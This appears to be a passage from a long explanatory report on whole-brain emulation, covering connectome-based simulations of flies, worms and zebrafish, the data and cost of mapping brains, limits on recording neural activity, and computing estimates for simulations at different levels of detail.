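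Gap junctions are channels that connect some neurons electrically, without a chemical transmitter. The 1986 worm map included about 600 of them, alongside some 5,000 chemical synapses. Gap junctions are hard to see in the electron microscope images that researchers use to build connectomes, and many maps miss some or all of them.

Less is known about glia. Some glial cells clear away neurotransmitter, which affects how long a signal lasts, and others wrap axons in insulation that makes spikes travel faster. A simulation might be able to represent these effects with a few fixed numbers, or it might need to model glia as active cells. Zanichelli and colleagues list glia among the features whose importance for a faithful emulation is poorly understood.

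### Many models fit the same wiring

Even if a connectome included every route by which signals travel, the modeller would still have to decide how strongly each synapse acts, how quickly each neuron responds and how easily it fires. Perhaps only one set of values would produce the right behaviour, in which case the modeller could find it by trial and error.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, found that even a very small circuit can produce almost the same rhythm with very different synapse strengths and neuron properties. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit that drives part of a crab's or lobster's stomach, all with the same wiring. Two versions that produce almost the same rhythm under normal conditions may react differently to a drug or a change in temperature, so someone who tries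 to copy the circuit by matching only its normal rhythm can easily choose the wrong version.

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied the same problem in larger networks. They used an artificial "teacher" network in place of a brain, and gave a "student" network the same connections but different neuron properties. When the student learned to match only the teacher's overall output, its individual neurons often behaved quite differently from the teacher's. When they also trained it on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its other neurons usually matched the teacher's too. The number of recordings needed depended mainly on how many independent patterns the activity contained, and much less on the number of neurons.

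This is the most hopeful result for anyone who wants to copy a large brain, because nobody expects to record from all of its neurons. However, the student started with the teacher's exact connection strengths, and the teacher had no neuropeptides or gap junctions, which a connectome can miss, so a real brain would probably require more. Zanichelli and colleagues think that passively recording activity will often not be enough, and that researchers will also need to switch neurons on and off and measure the effects, as Randi and colleagues did.

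### What the fly's wiring predicts

Wiring has done much better in the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of the adult fly's brain into a network of about 127,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. All the neurons have the same electrical properties. When one of them fires, it changes the input g to each of its partners by

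Δg = s × n × 0.275 mV

n is the number of synapses between the two cells, and s is +1 or −1 depending on whether the sending cell's predicted transmitter excites or inhibits. The 0.275 millivolts per synapse is the only value the researchers adjusted themselves. A neuron fires when its voltage rises 7 millivolts above rest. Because g fades within a few milliseconds while the voltage responds more slowly, the voltage rises by only about 16% of Δg. A single spike can therefore make a resting neuron fire only if at least 7 / (0.16 × 0.275) ≈ 160 synapses connect the two cells. With fewer synapses, several spikes have to arrive close together.

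Shiu's team first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire. This alone proves little, because Shiu's team had chosen the 0.275 millivolts to make MN9 fire, as Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. But the result did depend on the wiring, since MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations when the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths.

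The model also predicted effects that nobody had known about. One group of taste neurons, which responds to low concentrations of salt among other things, was thought to make a taste attractive to flies. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, except when the sugar signal was strong. Shiu and colleagues then activated these neurons in living flies and confirmed both predictions.

A second test concerned grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae each form many synapses onto a cell that triggers antennal cleaning. The model predicted that only one group would strongly activate this cell, which those connections alone would not suggest, and measurements in flies confirmed the prediction. In the model, the other group has a weaker effect because it also excites three cells that inhibit the target. Nobody has yet tested this explanation in a living fly.

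Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of their 164 testable predictions were correct. These predictions were fairly coarse, such as whether activating a cell makes the fly extend its proboscis. The figure doesn't measure how closely the simulated firing rates match real ones, and the researchers think the simulated rates are unlikely to be accurate.

Most of the 164 predictions came from a single experiment with 106 types of neuron.

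| | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

The model was right in 101 of 106 cases, or 95%, but answering "no" every time, without knowing the wiring, would have been right in 92 cases, or 87%. A more impressive result is that 10 of the 11 cell types the model predicted would cause extension did so. Excluding this experiment, the remaining predictions were 84% accurate.

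In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so activating an inhibitory neuron has no effect unless other neurons are already firing. Two of the cell types that the model missed were predicted to be inhibitory. A third, called Usnea, seems to rely on neuropeptides, because blocking its peptide production had the same effect as silencing it.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. They left 734 values open, such as how quickly each type of cell responds, and set them by training the network to detect motion in videos. They used no recordings of neural activity in training, but the simulated cells responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. So the wiring and the task together determined much that neither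 would have determined alone.

The method depends on knowing what a circuit is for. In the McGovern Institute article, Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, calls early connectome-based models promising but says the challenge will be extending them to a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do.

### Putting a wired brain in a body

A fly's brain receives signals that depend on how the fly has just moved, so some researchers connect brain models to simulated bodies. Minnick and colleagues did this in an October 2026 preprint. They used a newer connectome that covers the nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) as well as the brain, and did not tune any of the values they took from Shiu's model.

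Before adding a body, the researchers tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew. Seven passed, four failed, and four worked only in part or only with changes. In one of these last four, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers the muscle that launches an escape jump. The connectome contains only 13 chemical synapses between the giant fibres and the motor neurons for this muscle, because in a living fly most of the signal passes through gap junctions. In the model, the motor neuron did not fire. When the researchers added a connection equivalent to 208 synapses on each side, it fired once for every spike in the giant fibre.

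In the body, the simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources placed around it. When the researchers shuffled the neurons' partners but kept the number and sign of each neuron's connections, it reached only 18%. This is strong evidence that the pattern of wiring matters, but the wiring contributed less to the navigation than one might infer from the percentages. Minnick and colleagues wrote a rule by hand that compared the odour on the fly's left and right and steered the fly accordingly. The simulated brain gave this rule a single number representing how attractive the odour was. When the researchers removed the brain region that produces this number and entered a suitable value by hand, the fly again found every source in the test arena.

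Some of the activity in the model was very unlike a living fly's. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the cells that help store memories of smells. In the model it activated 68%, and most of them kept firing after the odour had gone. As a result, a punishment signal made the simulated fly avoid an odour even if the odour had been absent during the punishment. The researchers could correct this by weakening one class of synapses to 15% of its original strength, but they knew to do so because other scientists had already measured the activity in living flies.

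### The Eon Systems fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that works on brain emulation, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, announced that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly, and the claim spread widely.

Eon had combined existing parts. The brain was the model by Shiu and colleagues (Philip Shiu now works at Eon), with input from the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues. The body was NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed what the body sensed to the brain model, read the activity of a few chosen neurons, and turned it into commands such as "turn", "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers already trained to imitate fly movements then converted these commands into leg movements.

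Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more cautious than the announcement. It says the links between brain and body were chosen by hand, somewhat arbitrarily, and it calls the visual system's activity "decorative" because it has little influence on what the simulated fly does. A living fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon used only a handful. The company also says its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

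Critics objected that viewers could not tell from the video how much the brain model contributed. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body that can already walk and groom can hide errors in the brain that controls it. Even random signals might produce fly-like behavior. Minnick and colleagues describe an example in which other researchers linked a worm's connectome to a fly's body, trained the link to imitate real flies, and got the body to walk like a fly.

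Andregg has replied that uploading comes in levels. His reply has some merit, since Eon's brain model meets several of the minimum conditions for an emulation. It includes nearly all the neurons of the fly's brain, uses a real connectome, and runs at the timescale of spikes. But it gives every neuron the same electrical properties, so it hardly represents the diversity of cell types. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests testing the model's faithfulness by checking whether the digital fly has the same internal sense of direction as a real one, and whether it carries the memories of one particular animal. Eon hasn't shown either. "Uploaded" is a poor description of what Eon built, although connecting the parts was useful work.

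### Predicting activity in a zebrafish

Researchers need recordings from most of an animal's brain to compare its activity with a model's. The larval zebrafish is the best vertebrate for this because it is transparent and its brain has only about 100,000 neurons. Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 70,000 of these neurons in one fish for *ZAPBench*, a public test in which computer models receive a stretch of the recording and predict each neuron's activity over roughly the next half minute.

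The first models, trained only on the recordings, did better than simple guesses, such as assuming that each neuron would stay at its average activity, but they left a lot of room for improvement. Researchers are now mapping the same fish's brain synapse by synapse, so they will be able to add its wiring to the models and see how much the predictions improve. This will test what a connectome contributes more directly than any digital animal that merely looks right. The test will still be coarse, because the microscope took about one measurement per second and couldn't detect individual spikes.

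More recordings would also help, but perhaps slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss a similar project by Simeon and colleagues, who trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. If the trend in their results continued, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### Would complete data bring understanding?

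In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had the complete wiring and could record every transistor perfectly. They also knew what a correct explanation would look like, because engineers had designed the chip.

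In one experiment, the researchers disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Some transistors were essential for one game but not for the other two. Those essential only for Donkey Kong perform basic operations that the game happens to need, so it would be misleading to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". Other methods also found real patterns in the data, but none revealed how the chip fetches instructions and carries them out.

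The experiment shows that neuroscientists' methods can fail on a system far simpler than a brain, even with perfect data. That makes it hard to believe that better recordings alone will produce understanding. It doesn't prove that the methods fail on brains, because brains differ from chips in many ways and neuroscientists usually have hypotheses about what a region does before they start recording.

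But the same simulation is encouraging for efforts to copy a brain. Enthusiasts had built it by photographing a real 6502 and tracing its wires, and it played the games. The wiring diagram was enough to copy this chip because people already knew exactly what a transistor does and nothing important happened outside the wires. Copying a brain from its connectome would require similar knowledge of neurons, which come in thousands of types, but not an understanding of how the whole brain works.

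Understanding a brain may take longer than copying it. Researchers can work out what a neuron's activity means near the senses and the muscles, because they can control what the animal sees or watch how it moves. Deep inside a large brain, they often don't know what the activity represents, or whether the important signal is in the rate of spikes, their exact timing, or a pattern spread over thousands of cells. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, so much of any such pattern could easily be missing.

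## How much information must be collected to copy a human brain?

According to C3, copying a brain takes more information than anyone can gather or process. A list of a human brain's connections would be small by the standards of modern data centres. But to make that list, researchers would have to record images that take up at least 300,000 times as much space, and then find the connections in them. They would also need to record how the neurons behave while the brain is alive.

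### How researchers map brain tissue

Connectomics is the work of mapping neurons and the synapses between them. Most detailed maps come from electron microscopes, because an ordinary light microscope cannot show the thinnest axons or the gaps at synapses. The MICrONS project used this method on roughly a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, as described in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025). In 1979, Francis Crick had written that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a block of brain tissue that size and the firing of all its neurons.

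The mapping starts after the animal's death, when researchers fix the tissue with chemicals that hold its structure in place and then slice it. Bae and colleagues cut their block into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). A machine cut the sections while people watched it in shifts around the clock for 12 days. They were ready to stop it if it was about to lose several sections in a row, because thin axons are easy to lose track of across a gap.

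Five electron microscopes then photographed 26,652 of the sections over about six months. They produced 2 petabytes (two million gigabytes) of raw images, in which each pixel covers about 4 nanometres.

Next, software lined up the images, traced each cell from one section to the next, and marked the synapses. It found more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. But tracing software sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges pieces of different neurons, and a single bad merge can assign thousands of synapses to the wrong cell. Proofreaders have to find and correct these mistakes. Bae and colleagues have proofread only some of their neurons, so the block is not yet a finished connectome.

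### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

Shapson-Coe, Schalek and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, mapped a similar piece of human cortex, from the temporal lobe at the side of the brain. It contains about 16,000 neurons, 32,000 glia and 150 million synapses, according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*. The images take up 1.4 petabytes. If a human brain has a volume of 1.2 million cubic millimetres, images of all of it would take up

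1.4 petabytes × 1.2 million ≈ 1.7 million petabytes = 1.7 zettabytes

A zettabyte is 10^21 bytes.

This assumes that researchers would photograph the entire brain as finely as that piece of cortex. They would probably need this detail even in white matter, which has few synapses, because it consists largely of axons that they have to follow from one region to another. Halving the width of each voxel (a pixel with depth) multiplies the total amount of data by eight, while compressing the images would reduce it.

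Other data sets give similar totals. Bae and colleagues collected 2 petabytes from about 0.93 cubic millimetres, which scales up to 2.6 zettabytes for a human brain. The newest fly map uses voxels 8 nanometres wide, and at one byte per voxel a human brain would need 2.3 zettabytes. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* cites Swanson and Lichtman's estimate of about 2 million petabytes, or 2 zettabytes. This estimate is not fully independent, because Lichtman also worked on the human fragment.

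Imaging time is at least as serious a problem as storage. Imaging a human brain at the speed of the MICrONS microscopes would take about 3.2 million microscope-years, or about 3,200 years with a thousand microscopes. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* gives an older estimate of 10 million years to map all the synapses with the techniques of the time.

Slicing would be difficult too. Researchers have cut an entire human brain into sections for an atlas called BigBrain. *The BigBrainWarp toolbox for integration of BigBrain 3D histology with multimodal neuroimaging* describes 7,404 sections, each 20 micrometres thick, which is far too thick for tracing axons. At 40 nanometres, the same brain would make about 3.7 million sections, and a machine would have to cut each one across the full width of the brain without losing many in a row.

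### How large is the list of connections?

Suppose copying a brain required only a record of which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. A modeller could number the 86 billion neurons and list, for each one, the numbers of the neurons it sends signals to. Identifying one neuron takes 37 bits, since 2^36 is about 69 billion and 2^37 is about 137 billion. Bartol and colleagues found 26 synapse sizes in the rat hippocampus, and recording which of these a synapse has takes another 5 bits. Each synapse therefore takes 42 bits.

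With 8 bits to a byte, the two usual estimates of the number of synapses give

10^14 × 42 / 8 ≈ 5 × 10^14 bytes, or about 0.5 petabytes

10^15 × 42 / 8 ≈ 5 × 10^15 bytes, or about 5 petabytes

Even the longer list would take up no more space than the MICrONS images of three cubic millimetres of mouse cortex. The images of the whole human brain would be between 320,000 and 3.2 million times as large as the list.

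The map of a male fruit fly's nervous system, published in September 2026, shows a similar reduction in practice. Its images contain 160 trillion voxels, or about 160 terabytes at one byte each. Janelia, the research campus in Virginia that led the work, offers a 1.1-gigabyte file containing the full connection graph on its *Download the dataset* page. That file is about 145,000 times smaller than the images.

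The bare list omits much that may matter, including where on a dendrite each synapse sits, each neuron's shape and type, and whether a connection excites or inhibits. It also leaves out gap junctions, neuropeptides, ion channels, glia and the rules for how synapses change with experience. Researchers don't know how much of this a faithful copy needs, so 0.5 to 5 petabytes is best read as a minimum.

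Storing the extra detail would not be hard. If every synapse took 100 bytes instead of about five, the whole list would take 10 to 100 petabytes, still less than a ten-thousandth of the size of the images. Measuring the detail is much harder. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscopes capture little about which receptors a synapse has or how ion channels are spread over a cell. Software can make good guesses about some of this, such as which transmitter a fly's neuron releases, but much of the missing information is not in the zettabytes of images, so researchers would have to collect it by other methods.

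### The largest finished maps

Researchers traced the worm's neurons by hand, but the main maps since then have relied increasingly on software. For the female fly, the counts of neurons and connections come from Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly's brain*, and the size of the images comes from *On human nanoscale synaptome*.

| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Images |
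|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 302 | about 5,000 | about 10,000 photographs |
| Female fly's brain, 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million | about 106 terabytes |
| Human cortex, 1 mm³, 2024 | about 16,000 | 150 million | 1.4 petabytes |
| Mouse cortex, about 1 mm³, 2025 | over 200,000 cells, including non-neurons | 500 million | 2 petabytes |
| Male fly's brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 166,700 | 125 million between proofread neurons | about 160 terabytes |

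Only the worm and the flies have maps in which people have proofread essentially all the neurons. The male fly's map is the largest whole-brain connectome so far, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that helped lead the project.

To map a male fly's nervous system, researchers cut it into 66 pieces, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. They repeatedly scanned the surface of each piece and shaved off a thin layer, rather than collecting thin slices. This took seven microscopes 13 months. The whole nervous system has a volume of just 0.082 cubic millimetres.

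Published synapse counts for this map differ by more than a factor of two because some include every connection that software detected, while others include only those where researchers know which two neurons are involved. UKRI gives 124 million and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* gives 125 million, but The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports more than 300 million. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Cell* paper, reports that software detected 312 million sites where a neuron receives a signal. In 40.1% of these connections, or 125 million, both the sending and the receiving side belong to a proofread neuron.

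The smaller number is the right one for simulating the fly. It also shows that "complete" has a limited meaning here. Berg and colleagues are confident that they found essentially all the traceable neurons, and 98.9% of the neuronal nuclei they detected belong to a proofread cell. But about 60% of the connections have at least one end on a fragment that nobody has attached to a neuron. The researchers checked every fragment with more than 100 connections, so the remaining fragments are mostly small twigs. About 18% of the connections marked by the synapse-detection software were not real, and the software missed about 19% of the real ones.

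Proofreading the fly connectome took an estimated 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 23 million person-years, and human neurons are much larger than a fly's. With present methods, human labour is a bigger obstacle to a human connectome than disk space.

### What would a mouse brain cost?

A mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, is the usual next goal after flies and small fish. Asimov Press describes a 2023 report in which the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of mapping one. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 to $300 million. The images would take up about 500 petabytes. Human proofreading would cost another $7 to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years.

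The proofreading cost works out at $100 to $300 per neuron, in line with the roughly $100 that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for recent larval zebrafish projects, compared with $16,500 for the original worm. The Wellcome plan already assumes much faster imaging than MICrONS achieved. At MICrONS speed, imaging a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would have taken over 1,300 microscope-years, and the plan allows 100.

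Asimov Press now claims that a mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. The total is between a third and a half of what Wellcome expected to spend on imaging alone. Asimov Press bases this estimate on three recent techniques.

In expansion microscopy, researchers soak tissue in a polymer that swells, which can now enlarge the tissue twentyfold in each direction. A light microscope can't normally separate points closer than about 250 nanometres, but in tissue that has swollen twentyfold, this corresponds to about 12 nanometres in the original. Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes, and the method preserves labels that show which molecules are where, so it could supply some of the information that electron microscopes miss. The data problem remains, because tracing thin axons still requires very fine images, and each extra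 colour of label adds more data. An expanded human brain would also be about three metres long, so researchers would have to cut it up first.

Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, developed a way to make neurons produce different combinations of marker proteins, which researchers stain with coloured antibodies. If each of 20 proteins can be present or absent, there are 2^20 combinations, or about a million. A mouse brain has more neurons than that, but two neurons with the same barcode are only likely to be confused if they run close together. When tracing software loses an axon at a damaged spot, it can look for a fragment with the same barcode on the other side. Without barcodes, a proofreader would have to match the fragments by shape alone.

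PATHFINDER, from Google Research, uses AI to trace neurons and do much of the checking that proofreaders now do. Asimov Press reports that it processes about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. The fly team processed about 900 cubic micrometres per hour of human work, but the comparison is rough because the two tissues are so different.

Even at PATHFINDER's speed, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. If those are hours of human work, $100 million would pay only about $13 an hour, with nothing left for imaging. If they are hours of computer time, the work could run on many machines at once, and the budget is more plausible. Either way, the estimate seems to depend on barcodes and automatic tracing working well together.

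Researchers have used all three techniques on brain tissue, but nobody has used them together to map an entire mammalian brain, so the $100 million and the five years are projections. A mouse brain has about 6,000 times the volume of the fly's nervous system, and problems that are rare in a small sample can become common at that scale. The larval zebrafish will provide an earlier test of some of the methods. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have already imaged several whole larval brains and are proofreading them.

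Zanichelli and colleagues project that the cost could fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030. A human connectome would then cost about $86 billion, compared with $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron. Governments sometimes spend sums in the range of $86 billion, but whether anyone would pay that for a connectome is as much a political question as a technical one. A drop from $100 to $1 per neuron within a few years is doubtful, especially for human neurons, whose long branches take more work to trace than those of a zebrafish larva.

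### Why recordings of activity lag behind

Researchers can take months to photograph dead tissue because it no longer changes. They can record activity only in a living brain, and they have to measure its neurons at the same time to see how those neurons work together. They also have to measure each neuron about a thousand times per second, because a spike lasts about a millisecond.

No existing method does all of this for a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe three that can follow individual neurons:

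- Electrodes detect single spikes precisely. They now reach several thousand neurons at once, up from a few hundred in 2008, but they have to sit close to the cells, and pushing in more of them damages more tissue.
- Calcium imaging uses a protein that glows when calcium enters a neuron, as it does when the neuron fires. It can cover nearly all of a larval zebrafish's brain or about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. But the glow fades slowly, so spikes that come close together blur into one.
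- Voltage imaging uses a glow that follows the voltage itself, so it can show single spikes. So far it has reached tens of thousands of neurons.

Much of the difficulty is in collecting enough light. Measuring every neuron a thousand times per second instead of once leaves a microscope a thousandth of the time to collect light for each measurement. The images become dim and noisy, and compensating with a brighter lamp can heat the tissue or bleach the glowing protein. Most brains, unlike a larval zebrafish's, are also opaque. The MICrONS recordings reached only about half a millimetre below the surface of the mouse's brain.

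These limits explain why no one has recorded any animal's whole brain spike by spike. The microscope can record nearly all the neurons in a zebrafish's brain, but too slowly to catch each spike, and the faster methods cover too few neurons in larger brains.

MICrONS also shows that even a very good recording falls far short of the complete one Crick had in mind. Bae and colleagues recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons in a living mouse while it watched videos, and later matched the recordings to the wiring. But they included only excitatory neurons, and recorded them in 14 separate scans of about 84 minutes each, spread over several days. The data show how each of many cells responded to the videos, but not what all of them were doing at any one moment.

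The obstacle to recording the activity of a whole human brain is detecting every neuron's spikes, which researchers have no way to do, not the amount of data. If a recording used one bit per neuron per millisecond to mark whether the neuron had fired, 86 billion neurons would produce about 11 terabytes per second, or 39 petabytes per hour. An hour of recording would take up less than a forty-thousandth of the space needed for the images of the brain.

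Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the effective data rate of neural recordings, which combines the number of neurons with how often researchers measure them, has risen about a hundredfold since 2008. But they expect recordings of individual cells to cover only part of any large brain for the foreseeable future. Recording in people is harder still because the imaging methods usually require genetic changes to the neurons and an opening in the skull. Anyone copying a human brain would therefore have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their structure and molecules. If Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's results for artificial networks also apply to brains, recordings from a small share of the neurons could make that inference much easier, but nobody has yet shown this in a mammal.

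## How much computing does a faithful simulation need?

The computing needed depends on how much biological detail the simulation includes. By the best-known estimate, simulating a human brain's spikes takes about 10^18 FLOP/s, while simulating each of its molecules takes 10^43. The largest supercomputers have already passed the first figure, but the second is far beyond any foreseeable computer.

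### Levels of detail

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) sorted possible brain models into 11 levels, adapting a scheme from their 2007 Oxford workshop. The first three levels describe brain regions or groups of neurons. From the fourth on, each level keeps everything in the one before and adds finer detail, ending with quantum interactions. These are their figures for simulating a human brain in real time, to the nearest power of ten.

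| Level | What it adds | FLOP/s | Memory (petabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | the firing of each neuron, the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 10 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a cell | 10^22 | 10 |
| 6. Metabolome | concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 1,000 |
| 7. Proteome | concentrations of proteins, activity of genes | 10^26 | 10^4 |
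| 8. States of protein complexes | how proteins are assembled | 10^27 | 10^5 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | where in the cell they are | 10^30 | 10^6 |
| 10. Single molecules | the random behaviour of each molecule | 10^43 | 10^11 |

Finer levels need more computing partly because there are more quantities to track. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10^15 synapses at level 4. At level 6 they assumed 10^16 compartments (small sections of a cell), each with about 100 chemical concentrations, which makes 10^18 numbers to store and update.

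Smaller things also change faster, so the computer has to update them more often. At level 4, 10^18 FLOP/s is one operation per synapse per millisecond, which is about as long as a spike lasts. Level 5 has about 10^16 numbers to update, and each needs a million operations per second, because voltages change within a fraction of a millisecond and every update means solving equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's. This is why level 5 needs 10,000 times as much arithmetic as level 4 but about the same amount of memory. Molecules move so fast that simulating them takes steps of around 10^-15 seconds, which explains most of the jump in arithmetic at level 10.

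### Which level is enough?

A coarse model can be accurate if the finer details affect larger-scale behaviour only in ways that a simple rule can summarise. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Computers have it, so a program can emulate an old chip by tracking ones and zeros and ignoring the electric currents. Turbulent water lacks scale separation because small eddies keep changing the large ones. If brains were like turbulence at every scale, no practical simulation could be faithful.

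Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision, which is some reason to worry that small errors in a simulation would matter. But brains are noisy, so a copy only has to behave as the original might have with slightly different noise, rather than predict exactly what the original will do.

An informal poll at the workshop found a consensus that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants were more optimistic, while two others thought the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9. A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Sandberg and Bostrom worked, put the most likely requirement at around level 5, detailed electrophysiology. This was the judgement of a small group with a strong interest in emulation, and nobody had tested it. Even if the group was right, level 6 would require ten million times as much computing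 as level 4.

All these figures are for copying a brain. Carlsmith instead estimated the computing needed to match a brain's abilities, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project worked at roughly level 5. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015), Henry Markram and colleagues described a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with 31,000 neurons and about 37 million synapses. Each neuron had a realistic branching shape and ion channels, and the simulation ran on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer.

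Nobody had mapped the wiring of this piece of tissue, so an algorithm placed synapses largely according to where the branches of different neurons came close together. Markram's team then compared the model with experiments they hadn't used to build it, and it reproduced several of the findings, including a switch between synchronised and irregular firing when the calcium level around the cells changed.

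Markram wanted to do the same for the human brain. In Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, he compared the planned simulation to a flight simulator. National Geographic's *Will we ever simulate the brain* reports his argument that only a unified model could combine neuroscience's scattered findings and predict what nobody had measured. For example, he was confident that he could work out how each type of neuron behaves electrically from a list of its active genes.

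Markram's Human Brain Project was already controversial among neuroscientists when it was a finalist for a European Union grant worth a billion euros, according to Live Science's *5 Questions for the Man Who Plans to Build a Brain*. It won the grant and started in 2013. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists threatened a boycott in an open letter to the European Commission. They objected to how Markram and his colleagues ran the project and to a plan that cut cognition research from its core.

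Many critics also thought a large simulation was premature. Most of its values would be guesses, and Prinz and colleagues had shown with the crab's stomach circuit that very different values can produce nearly the same activity. Markram could reply that every model starts with guesses, and that building one shows which measurements are most urgent. But this is a better argument for a modest programme of modelling and measuring than for a promise to simulate a human brain within a decade.

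After a mediator's report in 2015, the project changed its management and Markram lost control of it. By the time it ended in 2023, it had produced brain atlases, software and a shared research platform called EBRAINS, but no faithful simulation of a human brain.

Reviewers raised similar doubts about Blue Brain's later work, which extended the rat model to 4.2 million neurons. In the reviews published with *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, one reviewer asked what conceptual insight the model provides. Another criticism was that most comparisons with living animals used responses to whisker movements, although the model covers a part of the cortex that has less to do with whiskers.

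### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The largest simulation with detailed neurons is now a model of the whole mouse cortex, which Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues presented in November 2025 in *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation*. The model has just over 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 brain regions. Its data came from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections (University of Electro-Communications, *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations*, 2025). The full model ran on Fugaku, one of Japan's largest supercomputers.

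Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that each neuron consists of hundreds of compartments, and that simulating one second took no more than 32 seconds. He said simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

Although the Fugaku neurons have hundreds of compartments, they are still simplified. According to Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, the simulation software supports only one neuron model, called "perisomatic". It places voltage-sensitive channels only at the cell body, so the dendrites have realistic shapes but can't produce their own spikes. The model also lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input.

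Fugaku's results allow a rough check on Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, report that the mouse simulation performed an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Running it in real time would take 32 times as much, and a human brain has about 9,600 times as many neurons:

7.31 × 10^15 × 32 × 9,600 ≈ 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s

This is about a fifth of Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^22, which is close for estimates made 17 years apart by such different methods. In practice, the computer's speed in standard tests would have to be much higher than either estimate, because the mouse simulation reached less than 2% of the speed Fugaku reaches in those tests.

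Arkhipov thinks that a model of a macaque's brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. If the running time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, each simulated second would take about six hours. He also stresses that such results are about technical feasibility and that running a model doesn't make it complete or accurate. The university's announcement includes no comparison with activity recorded in living mice.

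### As many neurons as a human brain

Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain already exist, but they use point neurons. Researchers at Fudan University published one in 2024 with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, running on 14,012 GPUs. They used MRI scans to set the number of neurons in each small region and the strength of the connections between regions. Then they adjusted the model until its activity resembled the signals in a person's brain scans at rest and during a visual task.

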